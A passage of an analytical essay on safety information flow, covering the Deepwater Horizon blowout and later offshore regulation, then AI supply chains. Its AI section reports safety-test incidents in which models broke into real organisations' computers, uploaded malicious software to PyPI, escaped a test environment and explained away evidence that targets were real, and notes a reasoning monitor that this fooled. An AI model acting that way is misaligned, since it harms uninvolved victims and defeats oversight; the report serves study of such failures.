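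There is good evidence that expectations mattered. A crew that believes the well is sealed will naturally look for other explanations of a strange reading. BP's Ross Skidmore, who had more than 30 years in the industry, said that after the final cement job people tend to think "everything is going to be okay" and start thinking about the next well. The Montara well off northern Australia had blown out in August 2009, also after the crew had cemented the last casing, and leaked for ten weeks. *Everything was fine* (Roberts, Flin and Cleland, 2015) examined the Deepwater Horizon crew's situation awareness, meaning what they noticed, how they understood it and what they expected to happen next.

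Group pressure is harder to establish. Vidrine insisted on a second test because the first result bothered him, which is unusual for someone who only wants confirmation. The most direct sign of pressure to agree is his claim that the crew joked about his concern, but Barbier gave that little weight. Hafle also failed to press his objection, even though he was hundreds of miles from the group. Groupthink is too easy an explanation for a bad group decision after the fact, especially when half of the people involved cannot describe what they were thinking.

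Cost pressure explains a different set of decisions. Barbier found that BP was trying to save money when it drilled the last 100 feet of the well with little or no safety margin, skipped the cement log and used leftover material as spacer. The commission's lawyers thought BP's weak risk assessments had made it easier to choose savings, because nobody had to weigh them against the added danger. But BP's engineers also flew extra centralizers to the rig when they thought they needed them, and stopped drilling well short of the planned depth. Cost is an especially poor explanation for the misread test. Nobody has shown that the men in the driller's cabin were thinking about cost. The crew had already spent hours on the test, and at $1 million a day, another hour would have cost about $42,000.

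The lack of procedures explains more of what went wrong. BP divided a well project into five stages: appraise, select, define, execute and review. Outside experts had to examine the plan before BP could start drilling, but BP required no similar review during the execute stage. Almost every decision that the commission's lawyers thought might have contributed to the blowout came in that stage. After the Deepwater Horizon arrived in February, the Macondo team used BP's formal process for managing changes only three times. It did not use the process when Kaluza replaced an experienced well site leader for the final days, although BP's guidelines required it.

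BP knew about this weakness from an internal review in 2008, which found that its engineers and operating staff in the Gulf did not fully understand the risk of major accidents and were missing signals as a result. BP introduced stronger risk assessments in 2010, but this was too late for Macondo.

Even so, BP and Transocean broke many of their own rules. BP's guidance called for a cement log, and Transocean's called for annual battery changes and a full test of the preventer's automatic system before each use. A Transocean supervisor said nobody had tested that system in eight years. More procedures would have helped with the pressure test, which had almost none, but elsewhere the companies needed someone to check that people followed the existing ones.

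The Chemical Safety Board stressed the gap between "work-as-imagined" by designers, managers and regulators and "work-as-done" by the crew. Transocean's instructions for gas in the riser are an example. If the flow was severe, the crew was supposed to send it overboard, away from the rig. The well control handbook listed this as the ninth step in a long diagnostic process, but at Macondo the first explosion came only about eight minutes after mud spilled onto the rig floor. The equipment's default setting also sent the flow to the mud-gas separator instead. Randy Ezell, the senior toolpusher, had worked on at least 60 wells and had never seen anyone send a flow overboard.

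This is a convincing account of the crew's last minutes. It is less useful as a general explanation, because every workplace, even one with a good safety record, has such gaps, so they cannot explain why this well blew out when others did not. The account can also seem to excuse plain mistakes, such as leaving the well open at 9:31 against Transocean's own policy.

Reader and O'Connor (2014), in *The Deepwater Horizon explosion*, considered the crew's decision-making and teamwork together with the companies' safety culture and the complexity of the whole system. Their account is closer to what happened than any single cause, but it is so broad that almost any new fact will fit it, and it gives a manager little help in deciding what to fix first.

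In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the 1986 space shuttle disaster, the sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's ordinary arrangements keep people from understanding what others know. Specialists divide up the work, each group sees its own part, and reports lose detail as they move between groups, even when nobody conceals anything. Transocean's handling of the Sedco 711 advisories and Halliburton's hard-to-read model report both fit this description well.

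The theory fits Halliburton's laboratory results less well, because the company sent BP some of its data but left out the worst foam test. The commission's lawyers called this selective reporting, though they could not establish whether anyone had intended to mislead BP. The simulations were certainly deleted on purpose. Clearer reports and better distribution lists would help people who want to share what they know, but would do little about a manager who orders his staff to destroy a result. Employees who produce such results therefore need a way to preserve them and report the order to someone outside the manager's control.

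## Rules for passing information between operators and contractors since 2010

After the blowout, US regulators required companies to write down and share much of the information that nobody had explained to the Deepwater Horizon's crew. For example, an operator must now give the government its negative pressure test procedure before the work begins and tell its contractors about known hazards. But nearly all of these duties fall on the operator. The rules do little to make a cementing company report a bad test result, and court rulings in 2016 and 2017 left the regulator largely unable to punish contractors itself.

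### Testing and displacing the well

When Macondo blew out, no federal rule required a negative pressure test. An interim rule in October 2010 made the test compulsory on all wells. In 2012 BSEE limited it to wells with a blowout preventer on the seabed or a mudline suspension system, which supports the casing at the seabed. A well like Macondo still needs the test. The current requirements are in eCFR's *Well Operations and Equipment*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations:

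1. The operator submits its test procedure, and its criteria for a successful test, with its permit application. If either changes, it must submit the change for approval.
2. The well must have two barriers in place before the test.
3. If there is any sign of failure, such as a build-up of pressure or a flow, the operator must investigate immediately.
4. If the investigation confirms a failure, the operator must correct the problem, notify the regulator's district manager at once and get approval for the retest.
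5. The operator must record all results, show them to the regulator on request and document the successful test in its final report on the job.

Under these rules, Kaluza and Vidrine would have had written criteria to apply. BP could not have changed the test on the morning of April 20 without going back to the regulator. The two men would also have found it harder to judge the test by flow alone, because the rule lists pressure build-up as a sign of failure.

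The weakest part of the test rule is the investigation, because the operator has to notify the district manager only after confirming that the test failed. Before the blowout, the men in the driller's cabin looked into the 1,400 psi reading and accepted the "bladder effect" as the explanation. A crew that made the same mistake today would see no reason to notify anyone. The rule does not require the routine call to shore that the commission's lawyers wanted, and nobody off the rig has to check the readings before the crew removes more mud.

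Because two barriers are now required, the crew runs the test on the last string of casing after setting a second barrier just above the shoe track, the bottom section of the casing. Oil and gas would have to get past both barriers to show up in the test, so a pass proves less about the cement at the bottom. BP's April 14 plan for Macondo had a similar drawback. But the crew no longer has to rely entirely on cement it cannot see, which is probably worth the loss of information.

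A separate rule covers displacement. Before replacing heavy mud with a lighter fluid that leaves the well underbalanced, the operator must explain its reasons to the district manager and get approval for a detailed written procedure. The procedure has to cover:

- the barriers in place for each path that oil and gas could take
- the tests of those barriers
- how the crew will use the blowout preventer during the displacement
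- how the crew will monitor the volumes and rates of fluid entering and leaving the well

The federal rule addresses the late changes to BP's abandonment plan and the crew's failure to compare volumes. Unlike Transocean's advisory after the Sedco 711 near miss, it does not specifically call for the expected pressures or the point at which the well becomes underbalanced. A schedule of expected pressures would have been very useful to Revette and Anderson at 9:08 p.m.

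The operator must send its displacement procedure to the regulator, but the displacement rule does not mention giving it to the drilling crew. A more general rule requires the operator to instruct people in the hazards before they start work on a well and to record when it held its safety meetings. That should get the main points to the crew, though perhaps not until the day of the work. The Transocean crew first saw BP's final procedure at a meeting at 11 a.m. on the day of the blowout, and a meeting like that might satisfy the rule today.

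### What operators must tell their contractors

In October 2010 the regulator also required every offshore operator to have a Safety and Environmental Management System (SEMS), a written programme for identifying and controlling hazards. The requirement was based on Recommended Practice 75 (RP 75), an API standard that had been voluntary. According to the rule's text, published on govinfo, the regulator intended to hold the operator accountable for the facility's overall safety, including whether its contractors had suitable safety policies.

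The current rules are in eCFR's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*. The operator and contractor must document an agreement on safety policies and practices before the contractor starts work. The operator must check the contractor's safety record, verify that its workers know their jobs and periodically evaluate their performance. It must also inform contractors of "any known hazards at the facility", such as fires and explosions.

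This last duty is the closest the rules come to requiring BP to tell Transocean's crew about the risks of the cement job. A poor cement job above a high-pressure reservoir is surely a known explosion hazard. But the examples of hazards also include slips, trips and falls, and an operator could warn a crew about explosions in general without mentioning that its engineers doubted the cement.

The duty to warn about hazards also applies only to the operator. The section on contractors does not require a contractor to tell the operator or other contractors what it has found. Halliburton failed to share most of its foam tests with BP, or any of them with Transocean, and this section would not have required it to do so.

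Other parts of the SEMS rule address different problems from Macondo:

| What the operator must document | Who must receive it | Macondo problem | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A review of each change to procedures, materials or personnel | Affected workers, including contractors, before the work starts | The changing abandonment plan; Kaluza's late arrival | The operator reviews its own changes |
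| A hazard analysis that covers previous related incidents | No named recipient | The Sedco 711 near miss; the March 8 kick | The operator can include only incidents it has heard about |
| Responsibilities, authorities and lines of communication | Field and office staff, as appropriate | Confusion after BP's April reorganisation | Who must explain a particular risk to the crew |
| A job safety analysis, listing the steps of a job and their hazards | Everyone on the job, who must sign it | The crew's late briefing, with no analysis of the hazards | The crew's supervisor leads it, and he may not know what worries the engineers |

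BSEE revised the rule in 2013. Operators now have to give workers, including contractors' employees, a way to stop unsafe work and report unsafe conditions. They must also identify one person or position with "ultimate work authority", the power to make final decisions about operations on the facility. That requirement would have helped with some of the confusion at Macondo about who was responsible for what. The right to stop work would probably have changed less, because Keith, the mudlogger, already had it on the night of the blowout and did not use it.

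### Bridging documents and paper compliance

An operator and a drilling contractor each have their own safety procedures, so they usually write a bridging document to settle which ones apply at a well. The Chemical Safety Board found that BP and Transocean's bridging document covered only six personal safety matters, such as the height at which workers needed protection from falls. It did not cover loss of well control.

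API responded to this kind of gap in 2013 with Bulletin 97, a guide to writing a well construction interface document. The document links the operator's SEMS with the drilling contractor's safe work practices and covers how the two companies will assess risks and manage changes while they build the well. If BP and Transocean had followed the guide properly, they would have had to agree beforehand on who would review a change like the April 20 test procedure. But Bulletin 97 is guidance rather than law, and it concentrates on the operator and the drilling contractor, so following it would not necessarily have given either company Halliburton's laboratory results.

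The Chemical Safety Board objected more broadly that companies can produce documents like these instead of managing the risk. Transocean's procedure for displacing the riser supports this. It did not mention blowouts, but it would have satisfied an auditor who checked only whether the procedure existed.

Both the regulator and the industry have gone beyond paperwork. The SEMS rule requires operators to verify that contractors are following the programme, and independent auditors must examine the programme. According to API (2019), the fourth edition of RP 75, released that year, gives guidance on how companies should deal with one another to manage risk, pays more attention to human performance and encourages contractors to use the standard themselves. These changes partly address the board's criticism, although audits can easily become another paper exercise.

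The criticism applies much less to documents that a crew has to use during the job. A crew can sign a bridging document and forget it, but a sheet showing that drill pipe pressure should be zero is harder to ignore, because the crew has to compare it with a gauge. The requirement to write down pass criteria for the negative pressure test is therefore likely to do more good than most of the general SEMS paperwork.

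### Foamed cement

The rules on cement do more to make operators explain their plans than to ensure that they receive test results. In a permit application, the operator must describe how it evaluated the cementing practices in an API standard on isolating rock layers that could release fluid into the well. It must also identify the barriers and cementing practices it will use for each string of casing. Such a requirement might have forced BP to explain to the regulator why it was departing from so many of the usual safeguards.

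API's guidance on foam stability tests is mainly for laboratories. API's rewriting of its testing standards is welcome, but a better test would not have solved the main problem in April 2010, which was that Halliburton had results from failed tests and did not send them to BP.

Neither the well operations rules nor the SEMS rule mentions foam tests. An operator that wants to see every result before pumping has to put that in its contract and enforce it. BP had asked for data but did not insist on a foam test result before ordering the job. A useful rule would therefore require the cementing company to send all its results, including failures, and the operator to confirm a pass before the crew starts pumping.

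### Live monitoring

In Houston, BP had live data from the rig but no policy requiring anyone to watch it. The regulator, BSEE, addressed this in its 2016 Well Control Rule, published under the general title *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf*. It required operators to be able to monitor such data on shore. BSEE loosened this requirement in 2019, and the current text no longer specifies where the monitoring must take place.

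The rule applies to wells with a blowout preventer on the seabed, to floating facilities with one at the surface, and to work at very high pressure and temperature. The operator must gather and transmit live data on three things: the blowout preventer's controls, the active system for circulating fluid, and conditions down the well if the drilling tools can measure them. It must also write a monitoring plan that covers:

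- the qualifications of the people monitoring the data
- how they and the rig crew will communicate
- what to do if the data or the communication is interrupted

The regulator can ask to see the plan and the data. The section on communication is the most valuable part of the plan, because it addresses BP's objection that people on shore would lack context.

The rule's wording leaves several gaps. Operators must "gather and monitor" the data, but the next paragraph requires only "the capability to monitor" it, so an operator could argue that nobody has to watch at every moment. The rule gives the person watching no authority to stop the pumps. It also covers the "active" circulating system but does not mention reserve tanks or overboard lines, both of which the crew used on April 20.

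### Whether the regulator can hold contractors responsible

Before Macondo, the regulator dealt with operators and left them to control their contractors. That changed in October 2011, when BSEE cited Transocean and Halliburton as well as BP. Hannan (2017), in *Fifth Circuit sounds death knell for BSEE jurisdiction over offshore contractors*, says this was the first time the agency had cited contractors. The citations started a six-year dispute over whether BSEE had the power to issue them.

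BSEE's first major setback came in a case about Island Operating, a company that supplied offshore workers. BSEE had cited the company in 2013 over an incident in 2012. In December 2016 a federal district court in Louisiana ruled that the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act, the law behind the offshore rules, gave BSEE no authority to enforce safety duties against contractors, according to Haynes Boone's *District Court Rules That BSEE Has No Statutory Authority* (2017).

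The more important ruling came from the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. After a fatal explosion in 2012 on a platform operated by Black Elk Energy, the government criminally charged the company and several contractors. The offshore rules are addressed to "you". In September 2017, in *United States v. Moss*, the court decided that "you" meant leaseholders, permit holders and designated operators, as JD Supra's *The Courts Strike Down Oilfield Contractor Penalty Liabilities* explains. The contractors were none of these, so the court upheld the dismissal of the charges against them under the offshore rules.

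The court also found that the agency's 2011 position "flatly contradicts" how the agency had interpreted the rules when it wrote them, as quoted in Katten's *The Fifth Circuit Restricts BSEEs Enforcement Authority Over Offshore Contractors*. *Moss* was a criminal case, but the court added that the new position was "hardly entitled to deference in the civil context" either. In December 2017 BSEE dropped its appeal in the Island Operating case.

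However, according to JD Supra, the Fifth Circuit declined to decide whether the law itself, as opposed to BSEE's rules, could apply to contractors. BSEE could therefore try to rewrite its rules to name contractors. The district court's reading of the law would be an obstacle, although other courts would not have to follow it.

BSEE does not seem to have tried. In a February 2026 proposal, it described its rules as generally applying to leaseholders and operators and also to "the person actually performing the activity". Those words come from an existing regulation, and repeating them does not overcome *Moss*, even though they seem to include a cementing crew when read alone.

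BP and Transocean each left safety work to the other. A regulator could reasonably hold only the operator responsible, since that gives the operator a strong reason to make sure somebody does the work. But contractors do most of the work offshore. Project On Government Oversight's *Ruling Limits Government's Power to Police Offshore Drilling* reported that a BSEE spokesman put their share of exploration and production at 81 percent in 2016, and warned that contractors might now have less to fear for contributing to a disaster.

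Contractors can still face lawsuits and charges under other laws, as Transocean and Halliburton did. But these usually come after serious harm, and even after the blowout Barbier assigned Halliburton no fault over the cement. A safety regulator could in principle act before anyone is hurt, by punishing a company for withholding a test result, but the rulings make that much harder when the company is a contractor.

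### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove rules that unduly burdened energy production. The Interior Department then told BSEE to review the Well Control Rule, which the Biden administration had tightened in 2023. BSEE's resulting proposal, *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (February 2026), was much narrower than the order might suggest. It would not change the rules on negative pressure tests, displacement or monitoring.

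The proposal mainly concerns reports of blowout preventer failures. Operators currently have to notify the regulator, BSEE, and the manufacturer within 30 days of identifying a failure, which helps others learn of a defect found on one rig. Under the proposal, operators would no longer send these reports to BSEE if it had chosen a third party to collect them. They would also have 120 days instead of 90 to start an investigation. BSEE expects to keep access to the results and sees no harm to safety. But it estimates that the whole proposal would save the industry only about $43,000 a year, which is a weak reason to give companies another month to start investigating a failed safety device.

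A final rule followed in June, also titled *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026). It added 23 industry standards to the regulations and updated 40 others, effective August 10. Most concern oil and gas measurement. The safety standards cover subjects such as bolts, offshore structures and equipment maintenance, and none is about communication between companies.

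The most important change for contractors would be to replace the third edition of RP 75 in the SEMS rule with the fourth, which has the guidance on how companies should work together. BSEE planned this in its *Regulatory Agenda* (2025) but does not appear to have published a proposal since. Only the edition named in the regulations is legally binding, so operators must still follow the third and can treat the newer guidance as optional. The agenda also included a plan to make future offshore rules expire after five years unless the Interior Department extends them, so a new SEMS rule might not last.

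On July 10, 2026, the Interior Department merged BSEE with the bureau that leases offshore areas to oil companies, creating the Marine Minerals Administration. The government had separated leasing from safety enforcement after Macondo, partly to prevent conflicts of interest. Stevenson (2026) reported in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* that Democrats and environmentalists thought the merger reversed a key reform. The department replied in its order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, that inquiries had traced the disaster mainly to company failures rather than to the regulator's structure.

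That is true of the immediate causes, but the old regulator also had not required the one test that could have exposed the bad cement. The order keeps all existing regulations in force and gives the new agency's director nine months to establish clear lines of authority for safety enforcement.

The new agency proposed another update of industry standards on November 24, with 30 days for public comment (gHale, 2026, *Offshore Measurement, Safety Standards Updated*). The requirements for negative pressure tests, displacement, contractors and live monitoring were still in force as of early December 2026.

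It is much less clear whether the rules have improved communication. There appear to be no public figures on how often contractors report bad test results to operators, or how often operators explain a job's risks to the rig crew. The department counted about 11,980 inspections of oil and gas structures in 2025, but this measures inspectors' activity rather than communication between companies. The Gulf has not had another disaster on the scale of Macondo, though such disasters were also rare before 2010.

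The regulator should already have some better evidence. Operators must notify it of every confirmed failure of a negative pressure test, so it could publish how many crews recognised a failed test and what they did next. It could also compare recorded pressures from a sample of tests reported as successful with the criteria in the permits, to see whether crews still explain away readings like the one at Macondo.

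## Who holds safety information in AI supply chains

Most AI products in late 2026 depend on several companies. A developer trains a model and supplies it to others. A deployer uses the model in a product or in its own work. A tool provider supplies software or data that the AI system uses while it runs, such as a calendar, a payment service or a database. Many of these products are agents, which pursue a goal set by a person but choose their own steps and tools.

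### What each company can see

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an app that transcribes and summarises doctor's visits. (Aspen Hopkins, the lead author, is not the Hopkins who wrote about Macondo.) One company trains a language model, and another uses data from two hospitals to adapt it for the app. Suppose the app also books follow-up appointments through a third company's calendar service.

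| Company | Can see | Usually cannot see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | How it trained the model, its test results, requests that reach its servers | What the deployer's users needed, and whether a wrong answer did any harm |
| Deployer | Its users and their complaints, its own instructions to the model, local failures | Training data, unpublished test results, failures at other deployers |
| Tool provider | The calls it receives, the account behind them, errors | The user's goal, the model's reasoning, often whether a person or an AI made the call |

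If the app leaves an allergy out of a summary, a doctor may notice and complain to the deployer. The developer may know from its own tests that the model tends to drop such details from long conversations, but cannot know that this patient had an allergy. If the app books the wrong patient, the calendar service receives a valid request and detects no error.

This division has exceptions. Some large companies fill two or three of the roles, and a developer sees much less if the deployer downloads the model and runs it on its own computers.

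Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe a similar split. In their account, developers know their models' limits but not how customers will use them, while the businesses that use the finished system know the use best but may never hear about its weaknesses. They give three reasons why a business may not know about a risk that it is supposed to manage:

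- another company in the chain knows about the risk but keeps it to itself, most likely for commercial reasons
- the company that created the risk does not know about it either
- the risk comes from the way several companies' products work together, and appears only in use

A duty to disclose safety information helps only when someone already has it. Otherwise the information has to come from testing, and someone has to test the whole system, because parts that work well enough alone may fail together.

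Agents make it harder to tell who holds safety information. Reed and colleagues point out that an agent can call tools and use other AI systems as assistants. A deployer therefore may not know in advance which companies its product will depend on, or whom to ask about hazards.

Their paper is a legal analysis funded by a grant from Microsoft, which sells AI services. The claim that knowledge is siloed is plausible, but they did not measure how often companies keep risks to themselves, and they qualify their explanation of the motive with "most likely".

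### How explanations degrade along a chain

Information can also get worse when every company honestly passes on what it has. Hopkins and colleagues studied this with a hiring tool. An employer has to explain why the tool rejected an applicant, but the tool relies on other companies' models to process CVs and recommendation letters. The employer cannot examine those models, so it has to combine its own explanation with its suppliers' explanations.

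An explanation here is a list of numbers that estimate how much the result would change if each fact about the applicant changed slightly. A common method, LIME, produces the list by making small random changes to the input and recording how the output changes. It can try only a limited number of changes, so every list contains some error. Each company then uses the chain rule from calculus to multiply its own numbers by its suppliers' numbers, which multiplies the errors too.

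For a simple chain of *d* models, one after another, the paper proves a limit on the expected error in the final explanation:

final error ≤ A^(d−1) × first error + B × (1 + A + A² + … + A^(d−2))

A is the factor by which each step can multiply the error it inherits, and B is the new error that each step can add. If A is 2, B is 1 and the first error is 1, the limit is 3 for two models, 7 for three and 15 for four. The paper also shows that no lower limit holds in general. But if A is below 1, the limit levels off as the chain gets longer.

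The researchers then ran simulations with small neural networks and artificial data. They varied the length of the chain and the number of suppliers behind each model, and ran 50 trials of 100 cases each. For each case, they compared the explanation assembled along the chain with one computed by someone who could query the whole system. The two diverged more as chains got longer and each model had more suppliers. An applicant who followed the chain's explanation would have had to change more about themselves to get a different decision.

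These were toy models, and the paper acknowledges that the training conditions were unrealistic. It also suggests that its result calls for care with any information passed along a chain, which goes beyond what the mathematics shows. Errors in a list of estimates multiply, but a sentence such as "this model failed its test" does not become less accurate each time a company forwards it.

The finding is still useful for regulators who want companies to explain automated decisions. A deployer could avoid much of the error by querying its suppliers' models directly. But a single explanation can take hundreds or thousands of queries, which the paper estimates could raise costs by several orders of magnitude.

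Deployers also depend on developers' choices. In a second case study, Hopkins and colleagues examined what happens when a deployer adapts a model that its developer trained to meet a particular standard of fairness. The deployer can undo the developer's choice, but only by doing somewhat worse on its other goals. An update to the original model can also break the products built on it. Teams within one company could sort this out among themselves, but a deployer may not even know what changed.

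### Evidence from companies and their staff

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examines who takes part in AI supply chains and what they can do when something goes wrong. It uses existing datasets and information about companies and products to identify six roles, including suppliers of computing power, suppliers of data, and intermediaries who adapt or monitor models. It then works through a health-care example in three imagined markets that differ in how much a few companies control the chain.

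Stopping a harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it are distinct tasks. Correcting a harm at its source requires somebody to find the source, which is difficult in AI supply chains because companies often publish little about what their products depend on. Many companies in a chain also don't know one another's identities. When a fault is discovered, a developer may have no list of the people to warn, because its direct customers have customers of their own.

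A customer's size also affects what it can find out. According to the stakeholder analysis, large business customers can have real influence over developers, while most users can see little of what happens further up the chain. A hospital group could probably insist on seeing test results, but a small app company would struggle to. This reasoning is based on hypothetical markets, though, so it does not show how often either customer asks or what answer it gets.

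*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of industry staff published up to August 2025. Most relied on interviews, with 27 participants on average. It found that staff had become more aware of possible harms and that more companies had adopted toolkits, guidelines and documentation. But staff often lacked training and support from their organisations, and the tools were poorly adapted to particular products and industries.

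That last finding matters for supply chains because each deployer that receives a general document about a model must work out what it means for a hospital or a bank. Staff had also begun to consult outsiders such as users and subject experts, but the review describes frequent friction when they did.

The evidence has large gaps. About 80 percent of the studies included participants from the United States, only nine included anyone from Asia, and only two ran controlled experiments. Most of the studies predate the spread of AI agents, and the review covers how companies handle AI responsibly in general. No one seems to have counted how often a developer, deployer or tool provider has held back a warning that another company needed.

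### What developers publish

A deployer too small to negotiate must rely largely on what developers publish. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025), run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. The December 2025 edition, which appears to be the latest, covered 13 companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney for the first time.

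Companies scored an average of 40 out of 100 on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, according to a summary by aicatnews, which calls the result a backslide. IBM scored highest, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest. The average was 58 in 2024, but the two figures are not comparable. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) explains that the new edition introduced new indicators, made several old ones harder to meet and added companies. Some of the fall probably comes from the harder test, but an average of 40 is still poor for the people who have to build on these models.

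In 2024 the researchers asked developers for reports before scoring them, and each developer disclosed previously unpublished information on about 17 indicators. Developers were therefore willing to share at least some of the missing information when asked.

Besides test results and technical details, a deployer needs to hear about failures after release. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) assessed how well 13 developers document this publicly and found uneven progress. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) says that its two authors reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports, and examined four practices, including the reporting of incidents and policy violations. They also warned that developers increasingly share information in private. Private sharing can suit a regulator or a large customer, but nobody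 else gets the information.

Many developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will identify and control the most serious risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" made it hard to tell what a company had promised. The study scored only written commitments, so a company with a vague framework might act more safely than its score suggests, but a deployer trying to work out what risks it is taking on usually has only the document.

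### What an outside reviewer saw in withheld material

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August with some material removed. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, read the internal version. One part of the report concerned misalignment, which means a model acting against its developer's intentions. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as their best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low. They attributed this mainly to the limits of the models' abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training.

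They viewed Anthropic's monitoring less favourably. Examples omitted from the public version led them to think it was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a deployer who read the public report carefully could not have reached that conclusion, because the report left out the evidence for it.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on the internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

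Two further reviews followed in November, after Anthropic had given METR much more access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the possibility that AI would greatly speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low. But unlike Anthropic, it thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then.

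The public saw less of the reasoning this time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but a deployer has to take METR's word for them. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so it is a greater loss that other experts cannot examine it.

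### Safety tests with a live internet connection

In July 2026 Anthropic found that its models had broken into the computers of three real organisations during safety tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find hidden information on a simulated network. Irregular, an outside company, supplied the test environments. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did.

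In the most serious incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into that company in four runs and got access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public registry of Python code. The software was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it.

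Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the internet connection, so a duty to report known hazards would not have helped. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies, while Fortune (2026) attributed the misconfiguration to Irregular. Anthropic acknowledged that checking every route to the internet before the tests, or watching the logs during them, could have helped.

Anthropic held a warning that the victims needed but had not read it. Its test records included the models' written reasoning, and in all four Opus 4.7 runs the model eventually identified the target as a real system in that reasoning. The earliest of these incidents dates from April, and Anthropic notified the three organisations on July 27. The two it could reach at first had not noticed the break-ins, so for up to three months they had no reason to change their passwords or look for damage.

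PyPI was in the position of a tool provider. Its security systems removed the package automatically, but PyPI could not tell from the upload alone that a safety test had gone wrong at an AI company, so Anthropic had to supply that information.

A competitor's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search. On July 21 OpenAI announced that its models had escaped a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. Anthropic began checking its records two days later and had found all three incidents by the following day. Shell and Transocean handled the Sedco 711 incident privately, so it could not lead another company to find its own.

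The search of about 141,000 test runs did not find every incident. In a later assessment, Anthropic reported a fourth, from January 2026, which it discovered in August while gathering records for METR to investigate. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious. All four incidents happened in environments from the same partner. Anthropic has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before running unreleased models without the usual safeguards.

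Anthropic also revised its explanation in the same assessment. In July it had said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to model failures, because the models' reasoning repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. It now thinks it was wrong to make such strong claims based on what the models wrote, and that the models tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real and pursued the task recklessly.

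A correct description of the environment would have been useful, but whether it would have prevented the harm depends partly on the model. Anthropic reran parts of the tests with altered evidence. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when there were signs that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 mostly carried on when the signs of a real target became clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model still took unauthorised actions online.

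Anthropic tested new monitoring software that reads a model's reasoning to look for dangerous behaviour, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it too treated the model's claim that everything was simulated as true. Other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

These accounts come mainly from Anthropic, which has an interest in how the incidents are presented. METR's investigation should provide a check, since its agreement covers records from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with METR.

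### Complaints that a developer could not interpret

Warnings also have to pass from users back to developers. In early August 2025, some users told Anthropic that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* says that these reports were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. The company began investigating in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and eventually found three separate faults in its infrastructure.

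Users could see the bad answers but not the infrastructure behind them. Anthropic could, but it did not recognise the pattern. Nobody concealed anything, and the reports reached the right company early, but the company took about three weeks to act on them. Meanwhile, a deployer whose product had started giving worse answers might well have looked for the fault in its own software.

A single customer's complaint is weak evidence about a model that serves millions of people. Deployers could make their complaints more useful by running the same test questions every day and reporting a measured drop in quality instead of an impression.

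### What the law requires companies to tell each other

Legal duties to share safety information with business partners are separate from duties to report it to governments, so a company can meet one set without meeting the other.

| Law or code | Who must inform whom | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XII | Developers of general-purpose models inform companies that build on them | Applies to new models since August 2, 2025 |
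| EU general-purpose AI code of practice | Developers that sign it inform the same companies | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Article 25 | Suppliers of models, tools and components inform makers of high-risk systems | Postponed with the other high-risk rules |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models inform regulators | Applies since August 2, 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models inform the state | Applies since January 1, 2026 |
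| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models inform the state | Due to apply from January 1, 2027 |

The EU's terms differ from the ones used here. Under the AI Act, a company that builds a product on somebody else's model is a "provider" of an AI system, and an organisation that uses the finished system is a "deployer".

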